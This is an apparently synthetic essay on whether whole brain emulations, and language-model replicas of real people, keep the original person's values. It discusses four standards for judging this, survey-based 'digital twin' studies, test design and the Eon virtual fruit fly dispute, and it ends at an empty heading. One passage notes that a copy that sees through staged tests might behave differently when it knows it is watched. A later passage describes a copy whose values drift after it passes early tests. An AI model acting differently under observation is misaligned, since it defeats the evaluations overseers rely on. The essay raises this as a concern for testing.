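# When a Brain Emulation's Values Count as the Original Person's

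## Brain emulation and four standards for keeping a person's values

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce the brain's causal workings and, through them, the person's behaviour. To make one, researchers would have to scan a brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on a sufficiently powerful computer. People often call this process "uploading", and nobody has done it with a human brain.

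Brain emulation has attracted people who worry about artificial intelligence, because a copy of a decent person might be safer to trust with power than a machine designed from scratch. One researcher, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls entering the field with a similar hope but has become less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing. The hope depends on the copy keeping the person's values, which can mean at least four things: the copy chooses as the person would; on reflection, it endorses what the person would endorse; the person approves of the copy; or the copy has changed only in ways the person could have changed too.

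### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some chosen level of detail. In the formal version, a system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I and yields outputs O through a function g:

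x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom accept a looser standard, since noise and chaos would make even excellent copies diverge.

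Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. The same problem would presumably arise with a moral dilemma that the writer never mentioned.

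This distinction was central to a 2026 dispute over a fruit fly. The startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, apparently controlled by a model of a fly's brain, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. The brain model switches on controllers that can already make the virtual body walk. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger, which are surely the parts of a fly closest to wanting anything, are largely missing. Critics pointed out in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that validating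 an emulation requires testing how closely its inner workings correspond to those of the original, and that good performance on a task cannot replace this test.

Emulating a human brain remains a distant prospect. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The largest complete map to date came out in September 2026 and covers the about 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain as still out of reach. A Stanford group plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital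 twin of human* (2026), the scientists will spend five years collecting the data for it, and doubts about its feasibility remain.

If an emulation reproduced every relevant cause in a person's brain without error, its values when first switched on could hardly differ from that person's. Real projects would fall short of this because builders have to decide how much biological detail to include, and they make mistakes. A reconstruction that misses synapses could erase or distort memories, as Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether a model counts as an emulation from the question of how faithful it is. Even a faithful emulation goes on to have its own experiences. Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect that personality, needs, desires and goals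 would shift once someone has left their biological body.

### What the 2008 roadmap counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom describe nine levels of success in brain emulation, numbered 1a to 6c. The lowest, a "parts list" (1a), is an inventory of everything in the brain at a given size scale, with its properties and interactions. The next is a complete three-dimensional scan (1b), and a "brain database" (2) combines the two. None of these three is an emulation. A "functional brain emulation" (3) produces some of the basic activity typical of a brain, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A "species generic" emulation (4) shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without matching any particular person, and an "individual brain emulation" (5) shows the activity characteristic of one particular brain.

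There are three top levels. A "social role-fit" or "person" emulation (6a) can fill a social role such as a job, and in the limiting case people who know the person well cannot tell its answers from the person's. A "mind emulation" (6b) has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had. A "personal identity emulation" (6c) is a continuation of the original mind, so a person about to be scanned would have reason to care about its future as their own.

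This list does not mention values. Level 5 requires correct internal and behavioural responses, which might include values, but the properties Sandberg and Bostrom spell out there are memories and skills, most of which the emulation should retain. Its activity need only resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. An emulation that had lost a person's generosity but kept everything else would still be far closer to that person than to anybody else, so it would pass. Level 6a comes closer to testing values, since friends would presumably notice a change of character, but only if it showed in the answers they happened to get.

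Sandberg and Bostrom leave all three top levels unexamined because they consider them poorly understood and hard to define in measurable terms, which was reasonable for an engineering roadmap in 2008. They say it is not obvious how these levels relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would achieve them. Their chapter on validation covers how much detail a model needs and whether reconstruction methods can recover a known network from artificial data, but not whether a person's motives survive.

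Later work comes somewhat closer to addressing values. Zanichelli and colleagues include "personality-defining characteristics" among the outputs for grading a model, ranging from no traits to a complete profile, though they leave the preservation of personality outside their scope. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the match between the emulation's behaviour and the original person's. They propose measuring it with a large battery of tests, including tests of memory, planning, language, social understanding and prosocial behaviour. The emulation should match the person's profile rather than score highly, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. They regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient, and because they expect goals to shift after uploading, they suggest running the first tests immediately after the procedure. Early testing is a good way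 to find faults in the copying, but it doesn't settle whether a later shift is a loss of the person's values or a change that person would have gone through in the same position.

The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, says that the criteria for success depend on what an emulation is for, and that researchers have not yet agreed on a full list. If someone wants a copy to be trustworthy, the list must include a criterion for what the copy cares about.

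### What "values" covers

Suppose a woman called Ana gives a tenth of her income to charity and refuses to lie at work before her brain is scanned. Her emulation gives nothing to charity and explains why. Whether it has kept her values depends partly on which of several meanings of "values" we use.

Ana's choices are the easiest to observe. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed this proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Observed choices also reveal only some of Ana's preferences, because most situations never arise. She may never have had the chance to save a colleague's job with a lie, for example. We therefore need to consider her choice disposition, meaning her tendency to choose in a certain way in a given kind of situation, whether or not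 she ever faces it. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions of this sort, that they depend on beliefs, and that the same disposition can have different physical causes. If he is right, a brain and a computer could share a disposition. Ana could also stop giving to her charity because she had learned it was a fraud, with no change in what she cares about.

Desires are states of mind that can conflict with a person's choices. Ana may badly want to keep the money and still give it away. Philosophers disagree about which states count as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether wanting water is fundamentally the same state as preferring mangoes to peaches or having world conquest as a goal. Here, a desire is any state of mind that draws Ana towards an outcome, even if she resists the pull.

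People also have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. Ana may wish that she gave gladly instead of grudgingly. An emulation that gave the same sums but was content to give grudgingly would have lost that wish, though no one could tell from its donations.

Ana's considered judgments are her conclusions, after thought, about what is worth doing or caring about. She may have concluded that a fifth of her income is the right amount to give without ever wanting to give it. Argument alone can change judgments, so they matter when an emulation offers reasons.

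"Values" is best used to mean a person's choice dispositions, desires, desires about desires and considered judgments, taken together. Two people can agree about everything an emulation does and still disagree over whether it has kept the original person's values, because one means choices by "values" and the other means judgments.

### Consciousness and personal identity

Philosophers writing about uploading have mostly focused on two other questions: whether the upload will be conscious, and whether it will be the same person as the original. Chalmers (2014) separates these questions in *Mind Uploading*.

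Biological theories of consciousness hold that only living tissue can have experiences, while functionalist theories hold that the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers defends the functionalist view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with devices that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. The person's consciousness must either vanish abruptly when a single neuron is replaced, fade while the person sincerely reports that nothing is different, or remain throughout. Chalmers finds the last option by far the most plausible.

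Organisation does not settle identity in the same way. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have all his qualities but would still be someone else, because if Chalmers were killed and the twin spared, Chalmers would be dead. If Dave's brain is scanned and left intact, both the biological person and the emulation are candidates for being the original Dave. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that Dave has survived as BioDave. Chalmers is unsure whether the answer would be different if the scan had destroyed the brain.

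Having the same values is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person. The twin presumably shares all of Chalmers's values without being Chalmers, and someone who loses their faith at forty is the same person with new values. Values are harder to separate from consciousness. An emulation with no experiences could be disposed to make all the choices Ana would, but whether it could want or endorse anything depends on whether wanting and reflecting require experience. This question matters less for safety, because an emulation that acts on altered values can do the same damage whether or not it is conscious.

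### The four standards

In each of the standards, "the original" means the person who underwent the scan, as they were at that time.

| Standard | What it compares | At what time | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The emulation's choice dispositions with the original's | The original at the scan; the emulation whenever someone tests it | An observer who knows how both would choose in the same situations |
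| Endorsement | The values that the emulation stands behind on reflection with those that the original would stand behind on reflection | After reflection on both sides | Each of them about their own values; an observer only compares the answers |
| Approval | The emulation's values with what the original would approve of | The original's view at the scan; the emulation's values then or later | The original, suitably informed |
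| Range | The emulation's development with the ways in which the original might have developed | Over the same stretch of time after the scan | An observer who estimates what was possible for the original |

The choice standard concerns dispositions, so a single act is weak evidence of whether an emulation meets it. A difference between what Ana and her emulation do counts against the emulation only if both face the same situation with the same beliefs. If the scan destroyed Ana's brain, nobody can test her in new situations, and the observer has to rely on records of her from before the scan.

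The endorsement standard compares what Ana and her emulation would each want if better informed or after more thought, rather than what they want now. This substitution is called idealization. Ana's side of the comparison is hypothetical unless she did the thinking before the scan, and her conclusions may depend on how long she thinks and whom she talks to.

Under the approval standard, Ana judges the emulation's values. She can approve of values she does not share. If she finds giving hard, for example, she may be delighted with a copy that gives easily. She can also reject values that she would have come to hold herself after ten years of thought. Much depends on what "suitably informed" means, because an Ana who has absorbed every argument that persuaded her emulation may be close to being persuaded too.

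The range standard allows value drift, the change in a person's values over time, because living people's values drift too. It doesn't require anyone to endorse the change. People become meaner as well as kinder, so a copy that became mean would pass if Ana could have become mean in the same way.

Each standard requires different evidence about the emulation that gives nothing. An observer applying the choice standard asks what Ana would have done with the emulation's income and its beliefs about charities, and also checks whether the emulation lies at work. The emulation's explanation is mainly evidence of its beliefs. The explanation matters more under the endorsement standard, where the observer asks whether the emulation would stand by its conclusion after thinking hard, and whether Ana would have reached the same conclusion after thinking as hard. To apply the approval standard, the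 observer presents the whole story to Ana before the scan, or to the best available estimate of her, and asks whether she can accept a copy that lives this way. The range standard requires biographical evidence. Some people who give a tenth of their income at thirty have stopped by fifty, and the observer has to find out whether Ana could have become one of them.

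## Language-model replicas of real people: judging a copy by its choices

The choice standard requires comparing a human emulation's choice dispositions with the original's. Nobody can do this yet, but researchers have run similar tests on replicas made with language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a transcript of an interview with a real person, or the person's survey answers, and instruct it to answer new questions as that person would. Then they ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

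Like the diary model in the previous section, these replicas are built only from a record of what someone has said, not from the person's brain. An emulation would go wrong for other reasons, such as missing synapses, so the replicas' scores don't predict how faithful an emulation would be. The testing methods carry over much better, because anyone checking an emulation's choices would also have to pick the situations, allow for the person's own inconsistency and decide how much disagreement to accept.

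### An interview study of 1,052 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to replicate real people with a language model. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, following a script sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. To create each replica, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

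The people and their replicas then completed the same four tasks. The first was a set of 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, with an average of 3.7 possible answers each. The others were a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games played for real money, and five experiments from published social science. In one of the games, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two weeks later the participants repeated the tasks so that the researchers could measure how often people give the same answer when asked again, which is called retest consistency.

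On the General Social Survey, the replicas chose the same answer as the person they copied 68.85% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, a corrected score of 0.85. Replicas given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. In the economic games, however, the interviews did not significantly change the size of the replicas' errors.

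In November 2026, Park and colleagues rewrote the paper as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, using a newer model and leaving out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Replicas given both a person's interview and their other survey answers now matched 72.8% of the person's answers. Replicas given only demographic facts matched 60.4%, and people matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. The interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For the remaining half, the model presumably relied on its general knowledge of people.

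The games again showed no improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas with the most information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have done slightly better, at 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The replicas played too much like someone trying to earn as much as possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a questionnaire is a poor way to test whether a copy would still be generous when that meant giving something up.

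### Digital twins of survey respondents

Other researchers have built replicas from survey answers, usually calling them "digital twins". Toubia (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering. In encouraging early tests, the twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from them, or 88% after correction for how consistently people gave the same answers when asked again. But nobody had checked how well a model would do with only a few demographic facts about each person.

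Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total, and gave the same tasks to their twins. Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, which sounds respectable until one sees the alternatives:

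| Information the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model answering as it normally would | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others have twins that also did. Peng and colleagues explain how it can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full information might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair is in the right order.

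Many of the errors also followed a pattern. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their originals did, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. The twins and their originals agreed less when one answer was socially desirable, and the twins seemed to lean towards that answer. This should concern anyone planning to test a copy's values, because a copy with such a bias could seem kinder than its original and still be inaccurate.

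In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built replicas of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel and tested them on the panel's regular questionnaires. The best version gave exactly the person's answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model with no personal information. The replicas were much better at reproducing the spread of answers across the whole group. That does little to show that they match individuals, since a set of replicas can reproduce a 60–40 split exactly and still give the wrong answer for many people. Errors were most common on questions that divide people and for respondents with unusual patterns of answers.

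*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports better results from a German panel, with an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. These figures come from the best of 60 ways of building the twins, and the test questions came from the same panel as the background information, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material. Park and colleagues' 2026 replicas agreed with their own person on 73% of survey items and with a generic replica on 64%, while Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they represented. Weak individual agreement is therefore not inevitable, but a high score on familiar kinds of questions does not guarantee a high score on new ones.

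### A formula for matching choices

The choice standard can be stated more exactly than "the copy agrees with the person most of the time". Let S be a set of situations, each of which includes what the chooser believes about it. In a situation s, Ana, the charitable woman from the previous section, chooses option a with probability P(a|s), and her copy chooses it with probability Q(a|s). One common measure of the distance between the two is

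d(s) = ½ Σ |P(a|s) − Q(a|s)|,

where the sum runs over all the options. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if Ana and the copy never choose the same option. The copy meets the standard for S, with tolerance ε, if

d(s) ≤ ε for every s in S.

Suppose Ana would report a colleague's minor fraud nine times out of ten, and her copy would report it seven times out of ten. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the copy passes if the tolerance is 0.25 and fails if it is 0.1.

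In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) reaches a similar measure by imagining a judge who tries to tell a person from a copy. The judge's advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0 if the judge is right half the time, as with random guessing. The copy's likeness is 1 minus this advantage. In the fraud example, a judge who sees a single choice and knows both sets of probabilities should guess "Ana" after a report and "copy" after silence. If Ana and the copy were equally likely to have made the choice, this judge would be right 60% of the time. The advantage would then be 0.2, which equals the distance d(s).

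Brunet's version shows why the test conditions matter, since a stranger who asks ten questions and a spouse who asks a thousand may reach different verdicts on the same copy. Brunet also distinguishes the average judge from the most discerning one, and the formula involves a similar choice. Requiring every distance to be small is much stricter than requiring a small average, and most replica studies report something closer to the average.

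### What a corrected score leaves out

Suppose a copy agrees with Ana on 68% of the items in a questionnaire, and Ana agrees with her own earlier answers on 80%. The corrected score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The correction is fair because a copy can't be expected to predict Ana's answers better than she can repeat them. But 0.85 does not mean that the copy has kept 85% of her values. In Park and colleagues' 2024 study, copies given only a handful of demographic facts scored 0.71, so copies built from interviews closed only about half of the gap between 0.71 and a perfect 1.

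The score can even rank a worse copy above a better one. If Ana gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question nine times out of ten, she will agree with herself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A copy with exactly her probabilities will also agree with her 82% of the time and score 1. A copy that always gives her usual answer will agree with her 90% of the time and score about 1.10, even though its choice probabilities differ from hers.

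A more serious problem is that the score is an average. Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She has no settled view on 40 of them, so her answers there are like coin tosses. She always gives the same answers to the other 60, and 12 of those involve possible harm to someone. Two copies also answer the 40 unsettled questions as if by coin toss. Copy A has a one-in-five chance of getting each of the 60 firm questions wrong. Copy B gets all 12 questions about harm wrong every time and the other 48 right. The table gives the average number of answers that match Ana's first set.

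| Type of question | Ana, asked again | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled view (40) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Firm view, no harm possible (48) | 48 | 38.4 | 48 |
| Firm view, someone could be harmed (12) | 12 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Total (100) | 80 | 68 | 68 |

Both copies score 0.85 and have the same average distance d(s), 0.12. Only the strict version of the formula distinguishes them, because copy A's largest distance is 0.2 and copy B's is 1. Copy A would be an unreliable colleague, but almost any test would reveal that. Copy B would seem almost identical to Ana in a test that left out the 12 questions about harm.

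Giving more weight to questions about serious harm would help, but someone would have to choose the weights. A separate pass mark for those questions seems better, because a copy could not then make up for failing them by agreeing with the original person about music or television.

### Choosing the situations

No test can include every situation, so the choice standard is only as good as the set S. A random sample of everyday situations usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a copy differs from Ana in one situation out of a thousand, a test of 300 randomly chosen situations has a 74% chance of missing the difference.

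Rare situations may also be the ones that matter most. Before people trust a copy with power, they need to know what it would do if it could hurt many people, or if nobody could stop it. Ana has probably never been in such a position. Testers can describe one to her and ask what she would do, but the economic games give reason to doubt that what people say about themselves predicts how they act when something is at stake. Testers could stage the situation for the copy, but if it saw through the pretence, they would learn only how it behaves when it knows it is being watched.

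A well-known test can also give misleading results if the copy already knows about it. Peng and colleagues looked for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version, probably because the language model had learned about the classic one from its training data. An emulation wouldn't know the psychology papers unless its original had read them, but it could remember how its original answered a questionnaire before the scan. Testers should therefore include some situations that are new to both the emulation and the original.

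A good set S would include situations where a mistake would do serious harm, situations where Ana's choices differ from most people's, and situations where honesty or kindness requires a sacrifice. The second group matters because a copy that had become more like the average person would still agree with Ana wherever she is typical. It would be wise not to rely only on a fixed list, but to have someone actively search for disagreements too, because a hostile tester is closer to Brunet's most discerning judge than a random sample.

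Even then, most situations will remain untested, and agreement in S does not logically imply anything about the rest. Linssen and Koene expect a model that reproduces a system's inner mechanisms to generalise better to unfamiliar situations than one fitted to its outputs. This is a good reason to expect more from an emulation than from a chatbot with an interview transcript. But the argument depends on how the copy works, so anyone who relies on it is no longer judging the copy by its choices alone.

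### Whether inconsistent answers give a fixed target

Park calls the participants' answers "our ground truth" in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, but the participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. If Ana says yes on Monday and no on Friday, it is unclear which answer a copy of her should give.

Across 53 surveys, Jenke and King (2026) found that an average of 23% of people gave different answers when asked the same two-option question twice, with only a few other questions in between. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, they conclude that much of this variation is part of how people make decisions. They reject the lack of a real view and bad question wording as the main explanation, and better wording made no significant difference in the four cases they tested. If someone chooses an option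 with probability p each time, the chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p), so a person who picks their favourite 87% of the time will contradict themselves about 23% of the time.

Jenke and King also tried to remove any uncertainty about which answer was better. In one survey, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and nothing else. The best strategy is to vote for Candidate A every time. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half of participants did not consistently choose the better option. These were imaginary, low-stakes elections, and people may have put little effort into them, so the results may exaggerate how randomly people act when the outcome matters.

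Moral choices can be much steadier when they are easy. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, individuals almost never changed their minds. In controversial cases, people went against their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

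These findings suggest that the target should be Ana's probabilities of choosing each option, as in the formula, rather than her answers on a particular day. Brunet likewise proposes matching the range of responses a person might give, and how likely each one is, instead of one exact sequence. On easy moral questions, the two targets are nearly the same. If Ana would never lie to get a colleague fired, human inconsistency doesn't excuse a copy that does so one time in ten.

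On hard questions, the probabilities are difficult to measure. If Ana chooses one patient 86% of the time, an estimate from ten sessions will have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to verify a tolerance of 0.05. Researchers could measure an emulation's probabilities precisely by running it thousands of times from the same saved state, but they cannot do this with Ana.

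Her probabilities may also change. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to the same participants' choices in different sessions, the models' predictions differed noticeably, which suggests that some people were changing how they decided. To learn what Ana was like at the time of the scan, testers would have to rely on choices she made over the preceding days or weeks, and she might already have changed her mind about some of them.

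### The case for judging by choices

Despite these difficulties, the choice standard has a practical advantage over its rivals because outsiders with different expectations and commercial interests can check and debate the same results. Peng and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance and published their data and code. Park and colleagues, three of whom have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, then ran several of Peng's tests on their own replicas. They reported that richer information reduced most of the distortions but did not change the excessive rationality in the economic games.

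An observer can also measure choices without access to anyone's inner life. Watching Ana and the copy is enough to estimate at least part of what they would do, but not the conclusions that the endorsement standard compares. Linssen and Koene ask that tests give consistent results and predict what people do in real life. Survey questions have a fair record of consistency, but a doubtful record of predicting behavior.

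Finally, the standard requires no theory of the mind. Brunet adopts an outside view because philosophers have not settled what consciousness is. Someone who thinks an emulation would feel nothing and someone who thinks it would be fully conscious can agree on whether it told the truth. They do need to agree on what the emulation believed at the time, so judging by choices still requires some assumptions about minds. But if Ana reliably refused to lie at work and her emulation, tested right after the scan, lies in the same circumstances with the same beliefs, both can conclude that the copying failed. Passing the test proves less, because a copy could make the same choices out of different values.

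## An emulation with gaps filled by machine learning: the same choices for different reasons

A copy can make the same choices as its original today but different ones next month, because it learns differently. In a 2026 online debate about whether brain emulation research does more harm than good, one critic described how a well-meaning project could produce such a copy. The brain scan is incomplete, so engineers fill the gaps with machine learning, training the replacement parts until the whole system behaves correctly. The result acts just like the person for about thirty seconds, then gradually diverges because the trained parts respond to experience differently from human neurons.

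Nobody has built anything like this, and the thirty seconds are an illustration rather than an estimate. But early scans of human brains will almost certainly have gaps, and machine learning is an obvious way to fill them.

### What a scan leaves out

The 2026 analysis *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with help from an AI model, divides emulation into two parts. Scanning records which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. "Functionalization" means finding the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. An electron microscope helps with scanning, but it shows shapes rather than chemistry, so it cannot distinguish receptor proteins that look alike.

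The slower rules are harder to find. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and scientists have had good equations describing this for decades. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and the brain adds and removes them over days and weeks. People learn through these slower changes, but nobody can watch them happen across a whole brain, because the microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue. Most existing brain models leave the slow changes out, so they may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot form new memories.

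Small errors in the slow rules could change someone's character without making them incoherent. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably resemble someone after long exposure to a drug, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotional control and personality. The comparison is loose, since a drug acts on an otherwise intact brain, but it suggests that a short conversation would be a poor test for such changes.

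Suppose Ana, who refuses to lie at work, has an emulation whose faulty learning makes it 0.1 percentage points more likely to lie each day. After thirty seconds, its chance of lying has risen by less than one in a million. If the testers allow a difference of 5 percentage points between Ana and the emulation, it will pass every test for the first 50 days. After 200 days, it will lie one time in five.

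### Why training weakens the case for trusting the copy

People who would trust an emulation usually do so because it works the way a person does. The critic objects that every trained part weakens this reason. Engineers train a missing part to do a job, and there are many ways to do it besides the human way. They can also score a system's usefulness much more easily than whether it is human. Training the system to imitate the person would help less than one might hope, because language models imitate people fairly well but don't carry what they have learned into new situations as people do.

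Much of the debate was about the critic's main worry, that half-finished emulations would speed up the development of dangerous AI, but some of the replies also apply to gap-filling. One participant argued that any sensible project would begin with flies and mice, then move on to small primates, and would find out which biological details matter long before anyone emulated a human. Ordinary scientists could check an emulated mouse with a battery of tests. This is a good way to catch errors in the kinds of learning that all mammals share. But a mouse has no views on lying at work, so even a perfect emulated mouse would be little evidence of whether an emulated human would keep such views or revise them as the original would.

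Another participant expected the first emulations to be "snapshots" that were accurate for a limited number of seconds, and thought they might still be useful. Restarting the copy from the same saved state before it had time to drift would avoid the problem. The critic doubted that an emulation of a human that ran for one minute would be much more useful than a modern language model. It couldn't hold a position of responsibility, because it wouldn't remember what happened the day before.

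In a third reply, a participant argued that copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. Even the fastest computers cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong quickly enough to play it in real time, so engineers would need to understand the brain's logic. This participant also believes that human drives depend on a few thousand specialised groups of neurons, separate from the cortex, which runs a more uniform learning process. If so, the location of a gap matters as much as its size. A trained substitute for one of these small groups might leave Ana's memory and intelligence intact but change whether other people's distress bothers her.

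Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* had a similar disagreement. One was optimistic about imperfect emulations because artificial neural networks keep working when engineers delete some of their connections or add noise, and brains evolved to cope with worse. Another replied that such errors tend to cancel out because they are mostly independent, but an error that affects every neuron in the same way does not. The example was LSD, a tiny amount of which is enough to transform how someone thinks. The first commenter answered that a dish of neurons would reveal the effect of LSD, so engineers could catch an error like that early. Both have a point, but tests on a dish of neurons would only catch errors that someone has thought to look for.

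### What the virtual fruit fly can establish

Eon Systems' virtual fly is a much simpler system, but it shows how trained parts can produce lifelike behaviour. When the company announced it, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* contrasted it with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data. According to the company's own technical account, the fly uses both.

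Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has over a thousand. Eon Systems uses two types for steering, one for forward speed and a handful of others, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The company compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The model contains none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn the brain's commands into steps in a living fly.

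The Carboncopies Foundation objects that the body model can hide mistakes in the brain model. If the brain sends a badly timed signal, the controller still turns it into a proper step, and even the output of a random number generator could look like fly behaviour. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment, which gives it few chances to make a wrong decision.

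A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem within weeks. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a virtual fly's body to a model of a nematode worm's nervous system and trained a network to translate the worm model's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, suggested that other researchers check whether a randomly wired brain could do the same. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically without a copied brain, controlled by a network that learned by imitating real flies.

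So the video shows that signals from the brain model can trigger suitable behaviours at suitable times, but it gives almost no evidence that the model makes decisions as a fly does. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was not a full copy of a fly, and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, replied to the critics that there are different levels of uploading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that, on this view, earlier brain models were partial uploads before Eon gave them a body. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded*.

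One part of the demonstration is more encouraging about using machine learning to fill gaps. The flickering brain activity in the video comes partly from a separate model of the fly's visual system. Its builders took the wiring from a real connectome, or map of neural connections, and trained the neurons' unknown properties until the network could perform a visual task. The model's predictions of neural activity then matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. Training can therefore recover something close to the real mechanism, at least if the wiring is right and the circuit is well understood. But the researchers knew the training had worked only because they could compare the model with recordings of real neurons. No comparable recordings exist for a human brain. The best methods for observing a living brain either are far too coarse to show single neurons or reach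 only about a millimetre deep.

The fly is a limited guide to an emulated person because its trained parts are mostly in the body, whereas Ana's would be in the brain, and because a fly has no considered judgments to lose. More generally, a system's success at a task is weak evidence of which of its parts are responsible.

### One choice with three explanations

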